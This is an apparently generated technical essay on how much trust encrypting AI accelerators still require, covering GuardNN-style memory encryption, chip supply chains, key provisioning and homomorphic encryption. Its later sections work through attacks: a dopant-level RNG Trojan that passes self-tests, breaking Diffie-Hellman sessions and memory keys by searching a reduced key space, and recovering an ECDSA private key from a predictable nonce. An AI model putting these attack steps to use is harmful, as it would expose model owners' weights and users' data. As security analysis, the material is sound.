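# Residual trust in encrypting AI accelerators: the compute die and its keys

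## Memory encryption in AI accelerators and how the chips are made

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Data-center graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. An accelerator constantly moves data to and from memory outside its main piece of silicon. Anyone who controls the server or can attach a probe to the wires in between could in principle read that data on the way. Some accelerators therefore encrypt part of the data they send out, and research groups have published designs that encrypt all the sensitive data.

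The circuits that multiply and add in an encrypting AI accelerator work on ordinary numbers, so data must be decrypted before they can use it. In these designs, that happens on the *compute die*, the piece of silicon that runs the accelerator's arithmetic. A customer who relies on the encryption therefore still relies on that die, on the firms that made and packaged it, and on whoever created and certified its keys. *Residual trust* is the trust in parts and people that a protection still requires even when it works. How much remains depends on what the encryption does during a session and on how many parties handle the chip before the customer switches it on.

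### What sits in the outside memory

A trained neural network is essentially a long list of numbers called *weights*, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. To run the network, the accelerator works through it one layer at a time, fetching the layer's weights and the previous layer's results from memory, multiplying them, and writing the new results back. The compute die has far too little memory to hold all this data. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which researchers in this field often use as an example, has about 24 megabytes of memory on the chip. The H100 GPUs examined in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) have 80 gigabytes each, nearly all of it off the compute die.

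Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, proposed an accelerator that protects the weights, the user's inputs, any training data, each layer's intermediate results and the final predictions on that route. They do not protect the structure of the network (how many layers, of what kind), which they regard as public.

### The cryptography involved

*Symmetric encryption* uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. The usual method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which works on blocks of 128 bits. On an encrypting accelerator, a circuit on the die called the *crypto engine* encrypts data leaving the die and decrypts data entering it. The engine uses a *memory encryption key*, and the die usually generates a new one for each session.

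Applying AES directly to each block has a flaw, which Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*: identical blocks come out identical, so someone watching the memory can see patterns in the data. Accelerator designers use *counter-mode encryption* instead. The engine encrypts a number that it never uses twice, the counter, and combines the result with the data bit by bit using exclusive-or:

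$$V = U \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(PA \,\|\, VN)$$

Here $U$ is the readable data, $V$ is what goes to memory, and $K$ is the memory encryption key. The counter is the block's physical address $PA$ joined to a version number $VN$ that increases with every write. To decrypt, the engine computes the same AES output (the "pad") and applies exclusive-or again. The pad depends only on the address and the version number, so the engine can compute it while the data is still in transit, which hides the AES delay.

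The scheme fails if a counter ever repeats under the same key. Suppose two blocks $U_1$ and $U_2$ get the same pad. Anyone who holds both ciphertexts can combine them, and the pad cancels out:

$$V_1 \oplus V_2 = U_1 \oplus U_2$$

The attacker needs no key for this, and someone who already knows one of the blocks can read the other.

Encryption alone does not reveal tampering, so designers add a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short tag that the engine computes from the data and a secret key. The engine recomputes the tag when the data comes back, and a changed block no longer matches. An attacker can still attempt a *replay* by saving an old block with its valid tag and putting both back later. The standard defence includes the block's version number in the tag and protects the version numbers with a tree of hashes whose root stays on the die, where the attacker cannot rewrite it.

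All this bookkeeping adds memory traffic. Intel's memory encryption for its SGX processors keeps a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, an overhead of 11 percent before counting anything else. GuardNN and a sister design, *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), avoid most of this traffic. An accelerator reads and writes memory on a regular schedule, so it can generate the version numbers from a few counters on the die (which input this is, which layer) and doesn't need the tree. With 64-bit version numbers and a network of fewer than 256 layers, an MgX accelerator could process $2^{56}$ inputs before it had to change its key. The extra traffic is no longer much of an argument against encrypting the memory. In the GuardNN simulations, the older kind of protection increased memory traffic by 35.3 percent on average when running models, while GuardNN with both encryption and tamper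 detection increased it by 2.4 percent.

A user and a chip in a distant data center share no secret at first, so they need a different set of tools. A *private key* and a *public key* form a matched pair. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A *certificate* is a signed statement, usually from the chip's maker or someone acting for it, that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. The matching private key is the *device identity key*, which is long-lived and unique to one chip.

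### One session on GuardNN

A GuardNN user sends work through a host, an ordinary processor that schedules what the accelerator does. Hua and colleagues designed the accelerator so that the host can be hostile. It stays outside the *trusted computing base*, meaning everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. These are the secrets in play:

| Secret | Where it sits | How long it lasts |
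|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | On the die, where the manufacturer put it | The life of the chip |
| Session key | On the die and on the user's machine | One session |
| Memory encryption key | On the die only | One session |
| The weights in readable form | With their owner, and on the die during use | On the die, only while the computation needs them |

The user asks for the chip's public key and certificate, checks the certificate, and sends back a public key. The two sides establish a session key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both compute the same secret without ever transmitting it. The chip signs the exchange, so the user can verify that the other party is the certified accelerator and not the host impersonating it.

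Starting a session also wipes any keys, data and hashes left from earlier work, resets the accelerator's counters and sets a new memory encryption key. GuardNN's keys come from a true random number generator on the die, a circuit that turns physical noise into unpredictable bits. Nobody outside the chip needs to know the memory encryption key, and no instruction exports it.

Next, the user sends the weights, encrypted under the session key. The accelerator decrypts them, re-encrypts them under the memory encryption key and stores them in external memory. The weights are unencrypted on the die between decryption and re-encryption, and again whenever a layer needs them. The user's input follows the same path.

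The host tells the accelerator which operations to run and in what order. Its instructions can be wrong, but none can make the accelerator write out unencrypted data. The host also supplies the version numbers for reading back intermediate results. A wrong number makes decryption produce garbage but reveals no data, because the accelerator controls the version numbers used for encryption.

When the computation ends, the accelerator reads the encrypted result from memory and re-encrypts it under the session key for the user. If the user has asked for integrity protection, the accelerator also signs hashes of the input, the output, the weights and the sequence of instructions with its device identity key. The user can check that signature to confirm that this particular chip ran the intended model on the intended input. Without integrity protection, a hostile host could corrupt the result but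 still could not read it.

Hua and colleagues timed these steps on a prototype running VGG, an image-recognition network. Once per session, fetching the public key and agreeing on the session key took 23.1 milliseconds, and importing the weights took 43.3 milliseconds. Importing each image then took 0.1 milliseconds, and signing its result took 4.8 milliseconds.

### The trusted manufacturer

A *threat model* is a statement of which attackers a design should withstand and which it leaves aside. In GuardNN's threat model, Hua and colleagues write that the accelerator "needs to be designed and fabricated by a trusted manufacturer", which must also "securely embed a private key specific to each accelerator instance" and provide a certificate. They also assume that no attacker can directly observe or change what happens inside the chip, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from its power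 consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

Hua and colleagues assume that the manufacturer is honest, and their experiments could not test that assumption. Their prototype ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a general-purpose chip that a user can rewire after buying it. Remote attestation is a signed report, checked by a distant party, of which chip is present and which firmware it runs. The FPGAs they used did not support secure remote attestation of the wiring, so Hua and colleagues present the prototype mainly as a demonstration that the functions work. Their measurements are good evidence that the encryption adds little overhead.

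Other designs start from much the same premise. In MgX, Hua and colleagues again have the private key "embedded by a manufacturer", and the certificate again comes from the vendor. The same four people wrote both papers, which helps explain the similarity. Xuan and colleagues, a separate group working mostly in Hong Kong, presume that the accelerator hardware is secure, including its processing units, control logic and internal memory, and treat everything outside it as hostile. They describe this as consistent with established threat models and cite MgX among them. The papers therefore agree mostly because one group adopted the other's convention, not because several groups independently judged that manufacturers deserve the trust.

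*SESAME* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2020), a design for accelerators that several customers share, states the purpose of this convention more explicitly. The platform has to assure the client that a trusted manufacturer provided all the hardware, which, according to the paper, ensures that it contains no *hardware Trojans*, malicious changes to a circuit made during design or manufacture. This follows only if the trust extends to everyone who had a chance to change the circuit. The assumption is reasonable for research, since a paper about memory encryption has to limit its scope, but a buyer who wants to know how much protection the encryption gives has to examine it.

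On NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, the boundary is a little wider and includes the memory inside the package. These GPUs encrypt traffic on the link to the server's processor (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). They leave the memory inside the package unencrypted behind access controls, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). Weights are readable in that memory as well as on the die, so the die matters on these GPUs too.

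### From design to delivery

GuardNN's threat model includes a single manufacturer. NVIDIA designs its chips but hires other companies for every phase of making them, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names seven as examples. TSMC and Samsung produce the wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Most of this happens in Asia, though NVIDIA is expanding into the United States and Latin America.

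Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a specialised programming language, and software converts the description first into logic gates and then into a *layout*, a drawing of every transistor and wire. The designer can see and change all of this, including the crypto engine and the random number generator. Design teams also commonly license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, so people outside the company may have designed parts of the die. The designer also chooses the *root of trust*, the hardware and fixed code on the chip that users have to trust and that all other checks start from.

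The layout is then transferred to masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the circuit. The *foundry*, the factory that makes the chip, uses light to print these patterns onto a wafer layer by layer, producing many copies of the die at once. Foundries often make their own masks, but some masks come from a specialist mask shop. The foundry and any outside mask shop see the geometry of the entire circuit. They may not get the designer's explanation of what each part does, but a skilled team at either could work out much of it and could alter a pattern before it is printed on the wafer.

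The layout the foundry receives does not contain any chip's device identity key. Dies printed from the same masks carry the same circuit, so whatever distinguishes one chip from another must be added afterwards or come from small random manufacturing differences. A foundry that only prints wafers therefore knows the design but none of the individual keys, although a change to the circuit might let it obtain them later.

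Some dies on every wafer are faulty, and a test house finds them by touching each die with fine probes, running test patterns through the circuits and comparing the results. The equipment needs unusually deep access to set and read the chip's internal state, and testing normally takes place before the ports that allow this are locked. One such port is JTAG, a standard interface for testing and debugging electronics. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that NVIDIA's GPUs disable JTAG in their confidential mode, which protects customers but doesn't restrict anyone who used the port before the sale.

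The *packager* joins dies, memory and substrate into a finished part and often tests it again. It handles bare dies and the connections between die and memory, and it could swap or add a component without seeing the layout. In practice the roles overlap. NVIDIA packages its chips with CoWoS, a process developed by TSMC, so the same company may print a die and mount it. Samsung appears in the annual report as both a foundry and a memory supplier.

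This sequence includes *key provisioning*, which means creating a chip's root secret, placing it in the chip and certifying the matching public key. The H100's device identity key sits in fuses, tiny elements that production equipment can set once and never reset. Gu and colleagues report that provisioning happens during silicon manufacturing and that afterwards only one security processor on the GPU can read the key. A buyer can't tell from this who sets the key, or where, because "silicon manufacturing" can cover several buildings and more than one firm. If the secret comes from outside the chip, whoever runs the machine that writes it could keep a copy, though the operator may never see a secret that the chip generates itself.

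The public half of the key goes to a certificate authority. For the H100, this authority is NVIDIA's own, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a guide from the confidential computing company Edgeless Systems. The authority needs to see only public keys, but it could sign a certificate for a key that belongs to no genuine chip, and a user running the GuardNN procedure could not detect this from the certificate.

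The chip's small control processors run software called firmware, which NVIDIA signs with a private key. During start-up, the GPU checks the signature before running the firmware. This stops a data-center employee from installing altered firmware, but whoever holds the signing key can still change how chips behave after they leave the factory, within the limits set by the hardware and without altering the silicon.

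Shippers, server builders and data-center staff handle the part last. They receive a sealed package, which they can most easily swap for another or attack through the wiring around it. Export policy can add another stop. According to the *2026 Annual Report*, the licence that lets NVIDIA sell small numbers of its H200 GPUs to specific customers in China requires an inspection in the United States before they ship. Nertney and Mandakolathur concede that by the time a server has started up, its operator has "implicitly trusted the hardware vendors", and they recommend attestation to check on those vendors. The signature on an attestation report traces back to a key the chip received on the production line.

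## Does encrypting memory remove trust or move it?

The user's dependence on keys that someone else created and certified is the last step of an argument that memory encryption has a ceiling, however good the cryptography. The argument has four premises:

1. The circuits that do the arithmetic need plaintext, meaning data in readable form.
2. So the compute die holds both the plaintext and the key that protects the data everywhere else.
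3. The user cannot inspect the die.
4. The user's evidence about the die comes from keys that its makers installed and certified.

If all four hold, the guarantee is at most as good as the die and its provisioning. An inequality expresses the same point. Let $G$ be the event that nobody but the owner is able to read the data, $D$ the event that the die gives nobody else a way to read it, and $K$ the event that nobody else can pass for the die. $G$ requires both of the others, so

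$$P(G) \le P(D \cap K) \le \min\{P(D),\, P(K)\}$$

A buyer who is 99 percent sure of the die and 90 percent sure of its key can be at most 90 percent sure of the protection. Stronger encryption, such as 256-bit keys instead of 128-bit, makes attacks that probe the bus harder, but it does not raise that limit.

### What counts as residual trust

To define residual trust exactly, we must specify a claim (such as "nobody but me can read my weights"), a protection, and the attackers that the protection is meant to withstand. A part or person belongs to the residual trust if its misbehaviour, combined with those attackers' efforts, could make the claim false even when the protection works as designed and everyone else stays honest.

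By this test, GuardNN's residual trust for secrecy includes the foundry but not the host, because the design assumes the host is hostile. Residual trust depends on the claim. A GuardNN user who turns off integrity protection relies on the host for correct results but not for secrecy. If two parties could break a claim only by working together, neither is part of the residual trust for that claim, which is the reason for splitting a computation between vendors.

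Residual trust differs from *trustworthiness*, which is whether a party deserves to be relied on. The residual trust includes a chip maker with a spotless record, because the outcome still depends on it, but excludes a dishonest courier who carries only ciphertext.

Residual trust also differs from the size of the trusted computing base. Engineers try to keep that base small because fewer parts means fewer bugs. Hua and colleagues reduced theirs to the accelerator alone, which removed the host's large machine-learning software stack, but users must still trust the same people on the production line. If two accelerators have identical circuits, but one generates its own identity key and the other receives its key from a contractor's machine, their trusted hardware is the same size, yet users of the second must also trust the contractor.

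Memory encryption can protect the user from a technician with a probe without protecting them from whoever built the die. An adversary could build a die with flawless encryption, meaning that AES is correct, no counter ever repeats, and every block on the bus matches what an independent implementation would produce from the same key. A technician would then learn nothing from probing the bus. But the adversary could also add a circuit that copies the weights after decryption and hides them in data the chip sends out. Checking the memory ciphertext would not expose this circuit.

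In the other, the die works as specified, but an attacker at the factory copied its device identity key. The attacker still cannot read the memory traffic, because the die generates the memory encryption key itself. Recordings of past sessions are also safe, because a GuardNN chip uses its identity key to sign the Diffie–Hellman exchange, not to compute the session key. But with a hostile host's help, the attacker can impersonate the chip to the next user by presenting its real certificate and signing a new exchange with the copied key. The user then sends the weights encrypted under a session key that the attacker knows. Taking the die apart in a laboratory would reveal nothing wrong, because the die takes no part in the attack.

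### Computing on ciphertext

*Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) is a direct counterexample to premise 1. The user encrypts a prompt and keeps the key. The server adds and multiplies ciphertexts, and when the user decrypts the result, it matches, up to a small error, what the same operations would have given on readable numbers. Even the adversary's die in the thought experiment would therefore have no readable data to copy. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for running such computations on several GPUs, points out that keeping the prompt secret then requires no trust in the server's hardware or software.

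The difficulty is that computing on encrypted data is slow. CKKS, the scheme that recent systems mostly use, can only add, multiply and rotate encrypted lists of numbers, so programmers have to replace other functions in a neural network with polynomials or repeated approximations. The server must also refresh each ciphertext after a limited number of successive multiplications, a slow step called *bootstrapping*. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) timed text generation by Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights in 32 layers. On an ordinary processor, bootstrapping took 360 of the 478 seconds that they attributed to each layer.

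Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model reads the whole prompt before producing its reply one token at a time, and researchers usually time the two stages separately. Jayashankar and colleagues reported reading a prompt in 43 seconds with Llama-3-8B. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed 366 seconds to read 128 tokens on one H100 with Themis, their open-source system. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *TurboFHE* that reading a prompt with 128 private tokens took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

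Generating the reply is slower still. Yu, Soto and colleagues estimated that Cachemir takes 1.61 minutes per token on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimated 5.18 minutes for its own method, also on an A100, and 8.16 minutes for its reimplementation of Cachemir. The two groups agree that Cachemir takes about 4.25 hours per token on a CPU, so the discrepancy comes from the GPU part. Both groups also calculated their totals from timings of separate modules. The true time on an A100 is probably between one and a half and eight minutes per token, depending on the implementation.

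*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, running on an H100 with NVIDIA's confidential mode on, produces its first token after 0.029 seconds and then about 123 tokens per second. At that rate a 200-token reply takes under two seconds, while under FHE it would take over five hours at Cachemir's own figure and about 17 hours at ROSETTA's. FHE is therefore roughly 12,000 to 38,000 times slower for generation and, using the TurboFHE result, about 3,300 times slower for the first token. The GPUs and prompt lengths differ, so these ratios could be off by a factor of several. They fall within the range of two to five orders of magnitude given in *FHECore* (2026), a proposal for adding FHE circuits to GPUs.

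These running times are falling quickly. For BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, a system published in 2025 took 602 seconds on an A100, and You et al. ran the same computation in 24.6 seconds. Specialized hardware may help too. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* reports that Heracles, a chip Intel demonstrated in March 2026, runs FHE about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best CPUs. Its lead over GPUs is presumably much smaller, since Cachemir ran 158 times faster just by moving from a CPU to a GPU.

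For someone who wants to protect weights, a bigger problem than speed is that all five of these language-model systems encrypt only the user's data and leave the weights in plaintext on the server. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. Cachemir and ROSETTA do include weight confidentiality in their guarantees, but only against the user, who never receives the weights. A company that rents GPUs to run its own model would still be putting its weights on someone else's hardware in plaintext.

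One could encrypt the weights as well, but memory would become a serious obstacle. Llama-3-8B's weights take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Jayashankar and colleagues put the memory requirement at 112 terabytes in the form FHE needs, and cut it by a factor of more than 100 by exploiting regularities in the encoded plaintext. That kind of compression wouldn't work on properly encrypted weights, because they look random.

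FHE also leaves some residual trust. The user's own device turns the prompt into numbers, encrypts it and holds the secret key, so premises 1 and 2 apply to that device instead. FHE also does not by itself prove that the server did the right computation, so a dishonest server could return a wrong answer. For a short private prompt whose owner can wait, FHE removes the need to trust the accelerator to keep the prompt secret. For weights, or for conversation at normal speed, premise 1 still describes the available options.

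### Objections to the other premises

Premise 2 puts plaintext and key on the same die, but a die can hold data without giving anyone a way to extract it. GuardNN has no instruction that exports plaintext, and an accelerator holds little data at once. A die with 24 megabytes of memory, like Google's first TPU, can hold less than 0.2 percent of Llama-3-8B's weights. These limits are good protection against a hostile host but weaker protection against whoever made the die, because the instruction set describes the circuit the designer intended, and because nearly all the weights pass through the die each time the model generates a token. A better objection is that several chips could share the computation so that none ever holds the complete data, though the user must then trust their vendors not to collude.

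One objection to premise 3 is that some people do inspect dies. A laboratory can remove the package, strip the chip layer by layer and photograph the circuit. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA leaves this kind of intrusion out of its threat model because dense wiring and protective layers make it difficult, and because it is likely to destroy the silicon. An honest inspector faces the same difficulty, and gets evidence about a ruined sample rather than the chip in the server.

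Gu and colleagues studied the H100 without opening the package. Using a server with eight of the GPUs, they modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between software and GPU, and substituted altered libraries where the code was closed. They still could not establish which of two security processors on the GPU sets up the confidential mode and produces attestation reports. NVIDIA staff named one in a talk, but NVIDIA's patents named the other. The researchers argue that this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, which is right if one accepts that boundary. For a customer still deciding whether to accept it, the failure of well-equipped specialists to settle a basic question about how the chip works suggests that premise 3 is close to true in practice.

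Premise 4 is too strong as I have stated it for the makers' keys are not the only evidence a user has.

Deliberate sabotage by a chip vendor seems unlikely, because the vendor has contracts and legal liability and could lose its market if customers caught it stealing data. But these incentives apply to the firm, and give little assurance about a particular chip or a contractor's employee who handled it. A narrower version of the premise still holds: a remote user's evidence about an individual chip comes from keys that its makers installed and certified.

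The attestation that Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend can catch outdated firmware or a wrong setting, but it is circular as a check on the vendor, because the signing key came from the vendor's own production line.

### Who can attack before and after

Encryption does more than replace one set of people to worry about with another, as the table shows. It lists who could get at a customer's weights, assuming a design like GuardNN.

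| Who | Without encryption | With encryption | What they need once the memory is encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician with a probe on the memory bus | Yes | No | A way into the chip itself |
| Administrator of the host | Yes | No | A flaw in the design |
| Foundry or mask shop | Yes | Yes | A change made before production, and a way to get data out |
| Packager or test house | Yes | Yes | Access to the part before delivery, and a way to get data out |
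| Holder of the firmware signing key | Yes | Yes | Altered firmware, and someone to load it |
| Anyone who copied the identity key | No role | Yes | A position between the user and the chip |
| Certificate authority | No role | Yes | A false certificate, and the same position |

Strictly speaking, encrypting memory does not move trust onto the die, because the foundry could attack with or without encryption, and users already had to trust the die. Encryption removes the need to trust the people who run the data center, but users must still trust the manufacturers and must now also trust the people who handle keys. Users also now depend on the die to keep their data from the data center's operators, a protection that unencrypted accelerators did not offer.

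No longer having to trust the data-center staff is a substantial gain. A dishonest technician can act on any day, after learning which customer's weights are on which machine. A foundry has to alter the circuit before it makes the chip, perhaps years before the weights exist, and usually without knowing who will buy it. The altered circuit, called a hardware Trojan, must then send data out of a chip whose normal outputs are encrypted, and someone must be in a position to collect it. Each requirement makes the attack less likely, and a foundry that tried it would risk its whole business if customers found out.

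Two things limit this gain. First, a technician can reach the machines in one building, but a change to the masks affects every die printed from them. Second, the delay applies to the foundry but not to people with keys. Someone who copied an identity key years ago can wait until the chip is running something valuable, and the holder of a firmware signing key can pick a target at any time. Memory encryption is therefore very valuable to a customer who mainly fears a bribed technician, but less so to one who fears a government with influence over the supply chain. That customer should examine the keys at least as carefully as the silicon.

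Confidential mode also slows workloads only modestly when the software is well configured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs with the mode on and off. With well-configured software, throughput fell by about 1 to 3 percent when running models and by 10 to 13 percent when training on eight GPUs. With poor configurations, it fell by 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they assumed that the mode was secure. They also incorrectly write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, where it is readable.

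### The positions of vendors, RAND and regulators

NVIDIA's stated exclusions mostly concern attacks after delivery. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the threats that the confidential mode should stop as software attacks, basic physical attacks, cryptographic attacks, and attempts to roll back software or replay data. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Neither list includes a dishonest foundry, packager or key handler. They say that hardware vendors provide ways to detect meaningful modification during shipping.

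Intel's exclusions also matter to NVIDIA's customers, because the GPU's confidential mode depends on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises that virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended an earlier attack to Intel servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. They placed a device on the memory bus, recorded ciphertext, and built a dictionary that mapped ciphertext to plaintext for data with few possible values. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice named after the attack, Intel acknowledges the work and keeps physical attacks of this type out of scope.

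Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had written that one of NVIDIA's goals was to stop devices inserted on the PCIe and DDR memory buses from leaking data or code. But NVIDIA relies on the processor's maker to protect the DDR memory, and Intel does not promise to stop this attack. Users of a server with an NVIDIA accelerator and an Intel processor must therefore still trust the technician who could attach a probe, at least for data in the host's memory.

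*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, is the best-known outside advice on protecting weights. It describes 38 kinds of attack and five security levels, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states. It recommends confidential computing to protect weights in use and treats supply-chain attacks as a separate category. The SL5 Task Force, a later effort to work out what the highest level requires, also treats the supply chain separately. This fits the table above, because encrypting memory protects against data-center staff but still requires trust in the manufacturers.

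A dispute in 2025 showed what happens when a buyer does not accept the vendor's word. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that such built-in access would also give hackers a way in.

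Both sides had commercial and political reasons for their positions, and the episode is very weak evidence that a backdoor exists. It is better evidence for the narrower version of premise 4. NVIDIA could have produced a valid attestation report from any H20 that supports the feature, but a regulator who suspects NVIDIA has no reason to be reassured by NVIDIA's own signature.

Trade decisions then mattered more than the technical question. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the weeks after the summons, and the licence in NVIDIA's 2026 annual report covers a different chip, the H200. That licence requires an American inspection, which, for a Chinese buyer who shares the regulator's suspicions, means another party handles the chip before it arrives.

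## When the foundry alters the encryption engine or the random number generator

A foundry that wants a customer's weights has to change the circuit before production and then get something useful out of the finished chip. The key is enough if the attacker can also record the encrypted traffic, because the key decrypts the weights in it. Llama-3-8B's weights take about 16 gigabytes, while a 128-bit AES key that protects them takes 16 bytes. The most worrying changes to an encrypting accelerator are therefore small ones that affect keys.

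| What breaks | What the foundry changes | What the attacker needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keys become guessable | The random number generator | Recorded ciphertext and some computing time |
| Keys leak | The crypto engine or a circuit beside it | Power measurements, or a copy of the chip's output |
| Data leaves unencrypted | The logic that decides who may read what | A way to set the Trojan off and collect the data |
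| Results are wrong | The arithmetic circuits | Sometimes an input that sets the Trojan off |

The evidence comes from researchers who built or simulated Trojans to learn what is possible. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) presented the best-known attack on a random number generator and noted that nobody had yet found a real hardware Trojan.

### A generator with few possible outputs

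Becker and colleagues attacked a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors by changing its *dopants*, the impurities a foundry puts into silicon to control how each region conducts. The wrong type of dopant in part of a transistor can permanently fix a circuit's output at 0 or 1. The attack adds no transistors and doesn't change the metal wiring or the other layers that inspectors usually photograph.

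In this generator, AES-based processing turns the bits from the noisy circuit into 128-bit outputs:

$$r = \mathrm{AES}_K(c)$$

Here $K$ and $c$ are 128-bit values that the generator keeps in registers (small storage circuits) and regularly refreshes from the noise. Becker and colleagues fixed every bit of $K$ and all but $n$ bits of $c$ to constants they chose. This reduces the *entropy* of an output, the number of bits an attacker has to guess, from 128 to $n$.

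With $n = 32$, someone who knows the constants has about 4.3 billion candidates to try. At a billion trials a second, that takes just over four seconds at most, and about two on average. Trying every possible 128-bit key at the same rate would take about $10^{22}$ years.

The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test. At each power-up, the test replaces the noise with a known stream of bits, runs it through the AES processing, and condenses four outputs (512 bits in all) into a 32-bit checksum that must match a stored value. An attacker who knows the test can try different constants in simulation until the checksum matches. In their extended version, Becker and colleagues (2014) estimate that this takes about $2^{31}$ tries, a small computation. The test still catches ordinary manufacturing defects, so nobody at the factory has a reason to question it.

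Intel left the usual test ports out of the generator because someone with access to such a port might read the generator's state. That protects customers from attacks on the finished chip, but it leaves the factory's testers with only the checksum. A longer checksum would make matching constants much harder to find, but the foundry also makes the circuit that compares the checksums and could alter that instead.

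Statistical tests did no better. With $n = 32$, the altered generator passed every test in the suite published by NIST, the American standards institute. These tests look for patterns, and AES output looks random even when the inputs differ in only a few bits, so a generator can pass even if somebody else knows the constants.

A search for exact repeats should catch this Trojan. With only $2^{32}$ possible outputs, a repeat is more likely than not after about 77,000 draws, because of the birthday paradox. An unmodified generator would need about $2 \times 10^{19}$ draws. However, the tester must be able to see the outputs, and the attacker can make repeats rarer by leaving more bits free. At $n = 64$, a repeat takes about five billion draws, but the attacker's search then takes up to 585 years at a billion trials a second, or seven months with a thousand times the hardware. An attacker willing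 to add circuitry, such as a counter that feeds into the output, could avoid repeats altogether.

### From weak randomness to a readable session

Suppose an accelerator like GuardNN contains such a generator. To start a session, the chip and the user run a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both know a public value $g$. The chip draws a secret $a$, used only for this session (an *ephemeral* secret), and sends $A = g^a$. The user draws $b$ and sends $B = g^b$. Both sides can now compute the same value, from which they derive the session key:

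$$S = B^a = A^b = g^{ab}$$

An eavesdropper sees $A$ and $B$. With good secrets on both sides, nobody knows a practical way to get from these to $S$ on an ordinary computer. But if $a$ can take only $2^n$ values, and the attacker can list them, the attack has three steps:

1. Compute $g^{a'}$ for each candidate $a'$.
2. Stop when the result equals $A$, which means that $a' = a$.
3. Compute $B^{a'}$, which is $S$.

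The attack works just as well if the user's secret $b$ comes from a perfect generator, because either secret alone is enough to compute $S$. The signature and certificate don't prevent the attack either, since the chip is genuine and did sign this exchange.

Each trial here requires a public-key calculation, which is slower than an AES operation. At a million trials a second, $2^{32}$ candidates take about 72 minutes. The attacker only has to do this work once, because every die printed from the same masks has the same constants and therefore the same list of candidates. At 32 bytes each, the corresponding public values fill about 137 gigabytes. Once the attacker has stored that table, they can break a session on any of those chips with a lookup.

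The figure of 32 bits applies only if one state of the generator determines the whole secret. Modern key exchanges often use 256-bit secrets, which need two outputs. Under light load, Intel's design refreshes its state between outputs, so two outputs contain 64 unknown bits. If the chip hashes the outputs together, the attacker has to search all 64. If it joins them end to end, the attacker can search for the two halves almost separately, which takes only a few times more work than before. Under heavy load, the generator produces several outputs before refreshing, and the same 32 bits determine all of them. These details can make the difference between an attack that takes an hour and one that takes centuries, and a customer usually can't see them.

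Customers can, however, look for repeats from outside the chip. If 32 bits determine the chip's secret, the public value $A$ will probably repeat within about 77,000 sessions. Opening that many sessions would take about half an hour at the 23.1 milliseconds the GuardNN prototype needed for a key exchange. The check is quick enough to be worth running, but finding no repeats rules out only the crudest versions of the attack.

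Unlike a stolen device identity key, a weak generator also exposes recorded sessions. Someone who can guess $a$ can decrypt a recording years later, without having interfered with the session.

The memory encryption key is at risk too, since it comes from the same generator. In Hua and colleagues' GuardNN, the version number for the weights stays constant while a model runs, so an attacker can predict the counter for any block at a known address. An attacker who records one block with guessable contents, such as a run of zeros, can then test each candidate key with a single AES operation. At a billion trials a second, testing them all takes the four seconds worked out above. The encryption was meant to stop a technician with a probe on the memory bus from reading the weights, but the technician can read them if the foundry shares its constants.

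Weak randomness can even give away the identity key. In the widely used DSA family of signature schemes, the signer draws a fresh secret number $k$ for every signature. If the signature is the pair $(t, s)$, the message hash is $h$ and the public modulus is $q$, then anyone who guesses $k$ can solve for the private key $d$:

$$d = (s k - h)\, t^{-1} \bmod q$$

If the foundry can predict the random number $k$ used in an ECDSA signature, it can compute the private key from that one signature. Some implementations avoid this by computing $k$ from the message and the private key instead of drawing it from the generator.

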